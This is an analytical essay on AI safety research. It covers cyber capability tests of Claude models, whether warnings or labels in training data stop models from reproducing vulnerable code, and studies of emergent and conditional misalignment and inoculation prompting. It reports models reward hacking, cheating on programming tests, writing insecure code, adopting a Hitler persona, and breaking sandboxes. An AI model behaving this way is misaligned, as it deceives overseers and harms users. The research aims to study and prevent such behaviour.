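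The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 counts more against the idea that leaving out practice will hold offensive skill down. Anthropic deliberately trained neither model on cyber tasks, and they came out two months apart. Yet Opus 5 caused crashes in twice the share of OSS-Fuzz targets, full Firefox exploits rose sixfold, and full exploits in ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, fits the same pattern. It completed no exploits in ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, and Anthropic said that its cyber skill, too, probably came from general ability. Across these models, both finding flaws and building exploits improved with general skill.

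The comparison with Mythos 5 supports the policy more strongly. Opus 5 was close to the Mythos class in programming skill. On CursorBench, a programming test, it came within 0.5% of the best score of Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. If two models program equally well but one is much worse at building exploits, programming skill can't explain the whole difference.

Another programming comparison is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat all other models, including Fable 5, on Frontier-Bench, but adds in a footnote that the older Opus 4.8 took over whenever safety filters blocked Fable 5 or Opus 5. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the filters' intervention rate on this test dropped from 42% to 5%. Some of Opus 5's lead may therefore have come from the weaker Opus 4.8 replacing Fable 5 more often.

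AISI's own tests found a much smaller gap. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a network with basic defences, which no model has fully broken into, it got one step further than any previous model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. AISI judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once they had a foothold. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attacks.

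Breaking into such a network may depend more on planning than on developing original exploits, which would explain why a good general model does well. But CyScenarioBench also tests planning over many stages, and Opus 5 did much worse than Mythos 5 on it. So the explanation that Opus 5 can find flaws but can't exploit them doesn't fully account for these results.

### What else could explain the gap

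Withheld training is only one possible cause of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. thezvi accepts that it played a part but suspects size is also key, since larger models tend to outperform smaller ones on the most complex tasks. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which would be consistent with Opus 5 being a smaller model.

A small general weakness could produce a large gap in exploitation without any difference in security training. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 90% of its exploits, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 60%. A test of a single step, such as causing a crash, would show little difference between them. ExploitGym, another test in the system card, gives some support to this explanation. In it, models try to turn 869 known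 flaws into exploits. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours, but thezvi points out that it fell behind when they had six. A model that is worse at long tasks would show the same pattern.

The comparison also depends on Mythos 5 having had cyber training that Opus 5 did not. Even then, Anthropic left practice tasks out of Opus 5's training, which is different from filtering security text out of the corpus. Anthropic's description of the training data mentions public web material and several cleaning and filtering methods, but no removal of security text. The data may well have included the SQL chapter and thousands of published exploits.

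It is also unclear what counted as a cyber task. Repairing a program that crashes on a malformed file is ordinary programming practice, and it teaches much of what a model needs to find memory flaws. It would be sensible to keep such tasks when training a programming model. If Anthropic did, Opus 5 had indirect practice at finding flaws but very little at exploiting them, which would match the OSS-Fuzz results. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't given enough detail to check it.

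Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and in ExploitGym the same model wrote the exploits and judged whether they used the intended flaw. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. The company did choose to avoid cyber training, but it reported no comparison showing how much of the gap came from that choice.

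### Later models

The overall gap closed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, two months after Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model's general ability at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

How strongly this result counts against withholding cyber training depends on whether Anthropic was still withholding it. The summary of the Opus 5 card stated that the company hadn't specifically trained that model for cyber tasks, but the matching paragraph for Opus 5.5 omits this. If the policy continued, general progress was enough to bring a model without specific cyber training level with Anthropic's best attacker of three weeks earlier, and withholding the training caused only a short delay. thezvi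 had predicted something like this in July, writing that staying at the size of an Opus model and avoiding cyber training "won't work for long". If Anthropic dropped the policy, the result is little evidence of what withholding can achieve.

By November there was a gap again, this time in finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test on 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. Some of these successes may have come from memory, since the vulnerabilities were public. The test also didn't cover exploitation, so it can't show whether the earlier gap there had returned.

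Across the whole series, the evidence favours the view that skill at finding flaws is entangled with programming skill. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws without targeted practice, and preventing that would probably have made it worse at programming. The evidence is less clear for building exploits. Withholding practice may have limited Opus 5's ability, but it still completed far more exploits than Opus 4.8, and by September the Opus line had caught up with Mythos 5.1.

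### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether removing data works, a developer would have to train models that differ only in their exposure to security material. The first would be trained on the full corpus. The second would be trained on the same corpus, with the offensive-security text replaced by an equal amount of ordinary programming text. The third would keep the security text but lose an equal amount of other technical writing. Removing any technical text might make a model slightly worse at programming, so the developer needs the third model to measure how much of the damage is specific to removing security text.

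Two copies of each model would then go through the same later training, with only one also doing practice tasks such as capture-the-flag exercises. This would separate the effect of reading about attacks from the effect of practising them, which Anthropic's series can't do.

The tests would need to keep the different skills apart:

- For programming, the models would write new programs and repair faulty ones. The developer would also count the vulnerabilities in their own code.
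- For finding flaws, they would search code written after the training data was collected, so that they couldn't rely on memory.
- For exploitation, each would start from the same set of crashes, as in the Firefox test, so that a model that was bad at finding flaws wouldn't automatically fail here as well.

The developer should run every test with and without a search tool. If the filtered model did badly without search but matched the unfiltered model with it, the filter would have removed only facts. The developer should also try adversarial fine-tuning on public exploits, since models have quickly relearned other filtered subjects this way.

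The best result for supporters of removal would be a model that programmed and found flaws as well as the other models but couldn't turn those flaws into exploits, even with a search tool. Defenders would lose fairly little from such a model. If programming skill fell along with exploitation skill, the developer would have to decide how much usefulness to give up. If exploitation skill barely fell, there would be little reason to filter security text.

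Model size is the main obstacle to testing whether filtering can remove offensive skill without removing programming skill. Filtering experiments have mostly used models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and even Opus 4.8 completed only 22 of 250 Firefox exploits. Models small enough to train several times would probably all score zero, so the developer would learn nothing from comparing them. Scoring partial progress, as ExploitBench does, would help a little.

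A large company could run part of the experiment much more cheaply by making two copies of one finished pretrained model and giving both the same later training, except that only one would get security practice tasks. The copies would have the same size and pretraining data, so any difference in exploitation skill would have to come from the practice tasks. This would test the policy that Anthropic described for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not the effect of filtering the corpus.

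## Whether a warning stops a model from reproducing the content

A developer who keeps the SQL chapter in the training data could put a warning above the faulty search page, telling readers not to use the code because an attacker can change the database command. A student who took the warning seriously wouldn't copy the page, but a model is trained to predict both the warning and the faulty code that follows it.

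For a warning w followed by faulty code c, the loss from ordinary pretraining splits into two parts:

L = −log p(w) − log p(c | w)

Training reduces both terms of the loss, so the model becomes more likely to write the warning and more likely to write the faulty code after it. The loss has no term that increases with p(c | w), the probability of the code given the warning, so it does not penalize the code.

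The formula doesn't settle what the model writes when there is no warning. Somebody who asks for a search page rarely supplies one, so the model either writes a warning itself or goes straight to the code. The overall chance of faulty code is

p(c) = p(w) × p(c | w) + (1 − p(w)) × p(c | no w)

The numbers below are invented. They show one model before training and two ways it might turn out after training on many warned examples.

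| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing a warning first | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of faulty code after a warning | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of faulty code without a warning | 15% | 5% | 60% |
| Overall chance of faulty code | 15% | 77% | 88% |

In outcome A, the model has learned to write faulty code mainly after warnings, while in outcome B it has learned to write faulty search pages in general. An experimenter who only counted faulty pages would find a high rate in both cases and might conclude that the warning had failed in both. But if the developer prevented the model from writing warnings, the rate would fall to 5% in outcome A and only to 60% in outcome B. It takes an experiment to find out which outcome is closer to how real models generalise.

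### Enkhbayar's experiment

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on five sets of examples. One set presented vulnerable code as correct. Another presented vulnerable code as something to avoid, with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". A third explained vulnerabilities in prose without code, and a fourth mentioned them only indirectly, for example in fiction about hacking or news about break-ins. The last set had only secure code. Enkhbayar mixed clean code into the sets to imitate realistic fine-tuning, where the material of interest is a small share of the data.

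Enkhbayar then asked each model for code that could easily contain a vulnerability, such as database queries, file operations and login checks. None of these requests had appeared in training. The table gives the share of outputs with vulnerable code and the share that repeated the warning text from the training examples.

| Fine-tuning material | Vulnerable code | Warning text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% |
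| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose descriptions | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect mentions | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The examples with warnings clearly taught the model to write vulnerable code, since the rate at which it did so rose from 16.7% to 76.7%. Enkhbayar also concludes that a warning provides essentially no protection, because the rates with and without warnings are "statistically indistinguishable". That conclusion is less secure, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

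Enkhbayar doesn't give the number of outputs per condition, but it was probably 30, because all six rates for vulnerable code are multiples of one thirtieth (5, 25, 23, 10, 7 and 3 out of 30). The 12% in the last column doesn't fit, so Enkhbayar may have measured the warning text on a different number of outputs. With 30 outputs per condition, the two highest rates differ by two outputs. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. But the 95% margin of error is wide enough that a warning could have lowered the rate by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 14.

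The same problem affects the lower rows. Enkhbayar notes that prose descriptions doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but if that means 10 outputs instead of 5, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in four. The results for indirect mentions and secure code each differ from the untrained model's by only two outputs, too few to show an effect.

### Whether the model kept the label

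Every output from the warning-trained model repeated the warning text. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign that the model learned a fixed pattern of a warning followed by vulnerable code, without learning what the warning was for. A more favourable reading is that the model still labelled the vulnerable code it wrote by telling the user not to use it, which the model trained on unmarked code did not do.

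The experiment can't show which reading is right. Outcomes A and B differ in how often the model writes vulnerable code without a warning, which couldn't be measured because the model always wrote one. It would have been useful to block the warning text while the model writes and count the vulnerable programs again.

Even on the favourable reading, the warning wasn't very informative. Every output had one but only 76.7% had vulnerable code, so nearly a quarter warned about code without the flaws Enkhbayar was looking for. A programmer who saw the same warning on every output would probably start to ignore it. If the warning were only a comment, it also wouldn't change what the program does.

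Enkhbayar also tried to correct the behaviour with 15 system prompts. Asking for secure code, telling the model to act as a security expert, and having it reason about security first had no effect. Telling it that security didn't matter raised the rate of vulnerable code from 7% to 20%, and telling it that its training might be compromised lowered the rate to 0%. These figures are hard to interpret because the starting rate of 7% is far below the warning-trained model's 76.7%, and Enkhbayar doesn't explain the difference.

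### The evidence from inside a model

To find out why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar used sparse autoencoders to separate the internal activity of a different model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, into features. One feature, associated with code execution, had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and stayed below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents warning about a vulnerability in the same way as writing one.

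That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. In both cases the model was writing vulnerable code, so some of its internal activity should be the same. The model could still represent the warning through other features. A better test would compare a model explaining a flaw in words with a model writing the flawed program. Another weakness is that the rates of vulnerable code came from Llama and the features came from Gemma.

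Setting four selected features to zero while the model wrote code left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%. Fine-tuning with the selected features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general programming ability. This suggests that a developer can prevent the behaviour during training, but it doesn't show that the model had failed to represent the warning.

This single-author study fine-tuned models with no more than 3 billion parameters, and pretraining could give different results. In a large corpus, warnings come in many wordings, repairs often follow the faulty code, and much of the same faulty code appears with no warning. A pretrained model would be less likely to put one fixed warning on everything, but it could also learn the flaw from the many examples that carry no warning.

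### Labels that the developer sets

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made a simple label work in pretraining. Their method, conditional training, automatically scores each sentence or line of code and places a control token meaning either good or bad before it. The model trains on all of the data with the ordinary loss. The developer then starts each generation with the good token.

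The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In one experiment, a classifier scored sentences for toxicity. The models' text had an average toxicity of 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditionally trained models also produced less toxic text when the team searched for prompts that would elicit it.

Conditional training doesn't penalize bad text either. It makes bad text more probable after the bad token, just as training on the SQL chapter makes faulty code more probable after a warning. But the developer controls the token. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that the program generating the text sets the probability of the bad token to zero. The user therefore gets only what the model writes after a good token, which in the invented example would be the 5% of outcome A.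 The markers in *Safety Pretraining* also depend on the developer using them during generation.

An ordinary warning lacks these advantages because its wording varies, no matching label marks safe code as safe, and nobody adds it to the prompt when requesting code from the model. It may also cover a whole page when only one line is faulty. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling single sentences or lines worked substantially better than labeling whole documents.

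One of their experiments involved code, but it tested style rather than security. The team labelled lines of Python by whether they followed the language's official style guide. Filtering out the worst files led to fewer violations than conditional training did. A security version would also need a tool that recognises vulnerable lines, which is much harder than checking style.

Control tokens give little protection once other people have the model's weights. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that the model still learns to produce the unwanted text, so someone with a copy could manipulate the tokens to get it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep control of the tokens.

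### Text marked as false

Researchers have also tested labels on false claims, usually by fine-tuning a model on invented documents. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on sets of documents that each supported an invented claim. One set described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another a dentist who doesn't exist. Some models trained on the plain documents, while others trained on the same documents with strongly worded warnings before and after each one that its contents were untrue.

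Penman then asked about the claims and counted the answers that treated them as false. The last two rows come from much shorter training on invented people and things.

| Subject | Plain documents | Documents marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% |
| The dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

The labels made little difference overall. The result for plain documents about the dentist is uncertain by 20 points either way, so it doesn't show that the label made matters worse. Both groups of models increasingly treated the claims as true as they trained on more documents. Penman notes that models follow such labels without trouble when the documents are in the prompt. The failure comes from training on them, so a model might respond sensibly when a user pastes in an exploit that carries a warning, but still learn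 to reproduce the exploit from the same page in its training data.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning it for each false claim on 40,000 invented documents and as many ordinary web pages. Disclaimers weakened the model's belief only when a claim was egregiously false, such as one that contradicts basic physics. An instruction to pretend that the claim was true did stop the belief from taking hold, so wording can matter.

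This suggests that warnings may be least useful for vulnerable code. A vulnerable search page looks normal and works for nearly every visitor, so apart from the warning, the model has little reason to reject it. But Slocum and colleagues trained models on claims about the world, not on vulnerable code, so their findings may not apply to code. They did ask models to write code, such as software for a smart oven, but only to see whether a false belief about baking temperatures would carry over into it.

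They also rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, which made no difference to whether the model adopted the false beliefs. A note saying that the SQL chapter comes from a respected security teacher might therefore do little by itself. The number of documents mattered more, with false beliefs typically appearing after 2,000 to 10,000 of them. A few examples with warnings might have much less effect than the concentrated training in these experiments.

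Models can learn a label if the training is designed to teach it. Penman built a module, called Goggles, that changes the updates a model receives while it trains on a document. Penman trained the module to reduce the difference between the answers of models in training and those of a copy that had been told the content was fictional. Models that trained on plain documents through the finished module treated the Sheeran claim as false in 94% of answers and the dentist as fictional in 76%. In-context distillation, which trains the model directly to match the answers of a copy that has seen the label, scored 95% and 100%. But it needs new questions and answers for every subject, while one Goggles module works on documents it has never processed.

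Even a successful label of this kind might not be enough for security material. The models trained through Goggles still learned the content and could repeat it as fiction. That is fine for a false story about a singer, because the user learns that it is false, but a model that writes out a working exploit and adds that nobody should use it has still given the user the exploit.

### Adding the missing penalty

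A developer can change the loss so that training no longer rewards the model for predicting the flagged text. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, they left the flagged tokens out of the loss but let the model read them, like the loss masking that Rathi and Radford used in medicine. In the other, they replaced the usual loss on each flagged token with an unlikelihood loss:

−log(1 − p)

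where p is the probability that the model gives to the flagged token. The penalty is 0.01 when p is 1% and 2.3 when p is 90%, so training pushes the probability down. This is the term that a warning doesn't supply.

The team wanted a model that could understand risky text without producing it. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens, about 212 million of them from toxic Reddit discussions. With either method, the model recognised toxic comments better and wrote less toxic text than one trained on the same discussions in the ordinary way.

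They also fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors while trying to stop it from writing the authors' names. "Fully correct" in the table means an answer gave all the right facts.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names left out of the loss | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

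The untrained model had a high rate because it copied names from the questions. Leaving the names out of the loss worked nearly as well as penalising them, and with either method the model kept most of the factual knowledge it would have gained from ordinary training.

In the SQL chapter, this method would flag the faulty lines and the hostile input but keep the explanation and the repair in the loss. The model would then practise writing a repair after reading a flaw, which is what a defender wants. But penalising the faulty lines might make the model worse at ordinary database code. In the toxicity experiment, the penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit discussions.

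Vulnerable code may also be harder to suppress than an invented name. A model cannot guess the name of an author it has never read about, but it can assemble a faulty database command from ordinary programming steps, such as joining two pieces of text. It would also learn from any vulnerable code that the developer failed to flag.

### Removing the code or warning about it

A developer editing the SQL chapter could keep all the code and add a warning. Alternatively, the developer could delete the faulty program and the hostile input, but keep the repaired program and the explanation that pasting a visitor's text into a command lets the visitor change the command. A reader would still learn what causes the flaw and how to avoid it.

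Enkhbayar's results favour deleting the code. The model trained on prose wrote vulnerable code in 33.3% of outputs, compared with 76.7% for the model trained on code with warnings. If there were 30 outputs in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 times. This is much firmer evidence than the comparison between code with and without warnings, though it still comes from one small model.

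Deleting the code may make models less useful to defenders. Enkhbayar measured how often the models wrote vulnerable code, but not how well they could spot it in other people's code. A model trained only on prose about SQL injection might overlook the flaw when a user asks it to review the code for a search page. Leaving the faulty lines out of the loss might avoid this, because they would still be in the model's input, but Wang and colleagues didn't try their method on code.

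Enkhbayar's requests were also ordinary requests for working software. The results therefore measure how often a model writes vulnerable code for its users, and not whether it can attack other people's software. A detailed prose account of an attack could still help a capable model write the exploit, so a developer who wanted to remove that ability would have to examine descriptions of attacks in the training data as well as code.

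## Whether educational framing changes a model's wider behaviour

In Enkhbayar's experiment, warnings did little to stop a small model from reproducing vulnerable code. Framing could still affect what else a model learns from such code. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained none of these things. They called this emergent misalignment. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for the same code for a legitimate purpose, the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared.

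This is the best evidence that educational framing can improve a model's behaviour. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some of the misbehaviour returns when a question resembles the teaching requests in the training data.

### Three datasets

Betley and colleagues compared three fine-tuning sets:

- In the insecure set, the user asks for help with a coding task, and the assistant supplies code with a vulnerability and doesn't mention it.
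- In the educational set, the assistant gives the same answers, but the user has asked for insecure code and given a legitimate reason. The reasons and the wording vary.
- In the secure set, the user makes the same requests as in the insecure set, and the assistant supplies secure code.

The search page from the SQL chapter would fit into all three datasets. In the insecure set, a user asks for a page that looks up products, and the assistant supplies the vulnerable version without mentioning the vulnerability. In the educational set, a user who teaches secure coding asks for a vulnerable page to show students, and the assistant gives the same code. In the secure set, a user asks for a working search page, and the assistant supplies the repaired version.

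Researchers test for emergent misalignment by asking each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, what it would do as ruler of the world, and what it thinks about women and men. In Dubiński and colleagues' version of the test, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and an answer that scores below 30 counts as misaligned. They leave out incoherent answers and, in most tests, answers that consist of code.

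After Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the insecure set, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Models trained on the educational or secure set showed no broad misalignment. Since the insecure and educational sets contain identical answers, the difference has to come from the requests.

Betley and colleagues suggested that a model infers what kind of assistant would give the answers it is learning. An assistant that slips a vulnerability into a customer's website is either careless or malicious, while one that writes a vulnerable page for a teacher is just doing what the teacher asked. If training treated each example as evidence about the assistant's character, the calculation would be:

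odds of malice after the example = odds before × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99. A malicious assistant would give an unsuspecting customer a vulnerable page 90% of the time, and a helpful one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. Seeing this happen raises the odds to 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. If the user asks for a vulnerable page, both assistants might supply it 90% of the time, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows how the same code could teach a model different lessons depending on whether the user asked for it to be vulnerable.

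### A coding task, a general question and a classroom

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the educational set write insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure set, even for people who don't ask for it. Their main coding test uses 100 tasks held out from the original training data. The framing therefore changed the model's wider behaviour without removing its ability to write insecure code or its habit of doing so.

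Tan and colleagues also found that a model trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers to general questions a small fraction of the time when they told it "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The original model gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction, so the instruction alone didn't cause them.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a much larger sample than Enkhbayar's. They wrapped each of the eight questions in a message saying that the user was preparing class materials and had a legitimate purpose. The message also said that the answer did not intentionally contain errors, so it didn't ask for anything harmful. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wrapping and almost never without it. The team trained seven copies of the model and sampled 100 answers to each question from each copy, for a total of 5,600 before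 exclusions.

Conditional misalignment is misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. In a second experiment on GPT-4.1, the same team reported results for both the insecure and educational sets. The table combines these with the coding results and the secure set's results from the main experiment.

| Training set | Asked for a search page | Asked a general question | Asked the same question in a classroom |
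|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Often writes the vulnerable page | 57.7% misaligned | 64.1% misaligned |
| Educational | Writes the vulnerable page about as often | 0.2% misaligned | 8.0% misaligned |
| Secure | Writes the repaired page, as in training | Almost none | Almost none |

The framing helped, since even on the classroom questions the model trained on the educational set was misaligned about an eighth as often as the one trained on the insecure set. But most of its remaining misalignment came from three of the eight questions. It gave misaligned answers 30.4% of the time when asked about gender roles, 16.5% when asked about a single wish and 14.4% when asked about ruling the world. If all eight questions count equally, these three account for about 7.7 percentage points of the 8.0% average. An average over many subjects could therefore hide a serious problem with one of them.

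GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. After training on the educational set, it gave misaligned answers to 0.3% of classroom questions and to 0.4% of questions presented as web-programming code to fill in. Nobody has explained why the two models differ, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for a new model.

It is also unclear which words brought the misbehaviour back. The classroom message included a phrase from the coding templates as well as the references to teaching and legitimate purposes. Tan and colleagues' shorter instruction suggests that mentioning cybersecurity teaching can be enough on its own, though its effect was small.

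A developer who presents attack material as teaching probably expects teachers and students to use the model. Their questions are the most likely to resemble the training requests, so if conditional misalignment carried over to such a model, it would affect these intended users most.

### Inoculation prompting

The educational set resembles a more general technique called inoculation prompting. The training examples include an added instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes that instruction when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and show it less when the instruction is absent.

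Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with school maths problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. Using an instruction about capital letters instead produced a model that wrote Spanish in normal letters.

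Their explanation is that the instruction makes the answers more probable, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour. Under the loss formula, if the model gives a token probability p, a training step pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the first word of a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.9 to 0.1. The capital letters are still improbable, so the model continues to learn them.

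A separate experiment supports this account. The team first taught a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character named Bob speaks Spanish and another named Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Telling the model it was Bob worked about as well as explicitly telling it to speak Spanish, but telling it that it was Alice worked less well than an instruction about capitals. An instruction can apparently work through something the model learned earlier, but not reliably.

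Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers to general questions, though the model still wrote insecure code. This complicates the idea that educational framing works by supplying a good motive, because the evil instruction supplies none, although both framings make insecure code an expected answer.

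The instruction's wording has to be relevant. An instruction saying that the model's code often had a subtle error worked, but a very similar one failed when it described the model as a code writer without mentioning errors. A meaningless string of characters also failed. A general note that a security text is "for education" might fail for the same reason, though these experiments didn't test one.

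A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to other unwanted behaviours, including reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. For example, a programming model may write code that passes the supplied tests but fails on any other input. The team changed the training requests to ask for that kind of code. Across four settings, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skills the team wanted to teach. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculation.

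That last finding gives developers an easy way to choose an instruction, but strong instructions may have a drawback. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a small Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The instructions that best prevented misalignment in normal use also triggered it most strongly when he put them back into the prompt.

Other triggers are harder to predict. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then gave it harmless instructions, including one to be truthful. Some of these also brought out misaligned answers, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

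In another experiment, the team trained a model on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had the same unusual format as the training data. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost eliminated this in most of the copies. But when the team put the instruction back, nearly every answer named Hitler, and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many answers. With a different training instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona. The team therefore treats these results as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect every time.

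### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

Inoculation prompting is already in use outside small experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a realistic reinforcement-learning setup. Their models had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which had led to broader misbehaviour. The researchers inoculated them by telling them during training that such cheating was acceptable. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

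The reduction is much larger than one might expect from the fragile results above, and Dubiński and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Anthropic's models learned from answers they had generated themselves, with the permissive instruction already in place. They also wrote out their reasoning before answering, which could provide another harmless explanation for the cheating. And cheating on a programming test is less closely associated with malice than planting vulnerabilities or imitating Hitler, so an instruction may break the association more easily.

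The testing also differed, because Anthropic's team measured misbehaviour without the training instruction. The 75 to 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how the model would behave if a user's prompt resembled that instruction. The team also edited finished attempts to include permission to cheat, then fine-tuned a model on them. That model was still misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent.

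After ordinary safety training in the same project, the models that had learned to cheat looked well behaved in chat-like conversations, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agent tests. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning about judging agents by short written answers. The experiments with the educational set used such answers, so they may have missed misbehaviour that would appear when a model has tools and a long task.

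Dubiński and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps, using a set of deliberately false answers to trivia questions. They trained the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers from another model, then put the training instruction back into the prompt. Misalignment was 6.3% when they removed the reasoning from the training answers and 3.1% when they kept it. Keeping the reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, another open model, which gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time after training with it. Reasoning may therefore have helped Anthropic's models, but it isn't a reliable remedy.

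### Training on a model's own answers

Claude wrote the answers in the educational set, so GPT-4.1 was learning to imitate another model's code. To test whether this mattered, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own insecure answers to the educational requests. They sampled ten answers per request and used three AI judges to keep only code with a real vulnerability. They then trained GPT-4.1 either on about 4,500 of these answers or on Claude's original answers to the same requests.

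Training the model on its own answers reduced conditional misalignment from 8.0% to 0%. A repeat with a slightly different way of generating the answers gave nearly the same result. The team also tried requests in which a user wanted bad security advice as examples for a workshop. Each percentage in the table is the share of misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training context, which for the trivia tests meant restoring the exact training instruction.

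| Training material | Model trained | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| The same test, repeated | GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 0.05% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| False trivia answers, short instruction | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| False trivia answers, longer instruction | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
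| False trivia answers, longer instruction | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Educational framing and training on a model's own answers seem to prevent misalignment in combination, since neither was enough alone. GPT-4.1's own insecure code may have been milder than Claude's, as it caused less misalignment on general questions without educational framing (28.7% against 57.7%). But that can't explain the result for security advice, where GPT-4.1's own answers caused more misalignment than another model's without the framing (76.8% against 56.3%) and none with it.

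The result fits Tan and colleagues' explanation based on surprise. Given a request for a vulnerable page, the page a model wrote itself is fairly predictable to that model, so training on it changes little. A page written by another model may contain choices that the request doesn't account for, and training teaches the model those choices too.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this idea with false trivia answers from five models. They sorted the answers into five groups by how probable they were under the model being trained, then trained a separate copy of the model on each group. When the prompt included the training instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most predictable group, 8.7% after the fourth most predictable and 7.4% after the least predictable. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7% for the most predictable group to 15.8% for the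 fourth. This suggests that the distance between the training text and the model's own style matters more than which model wrote it.

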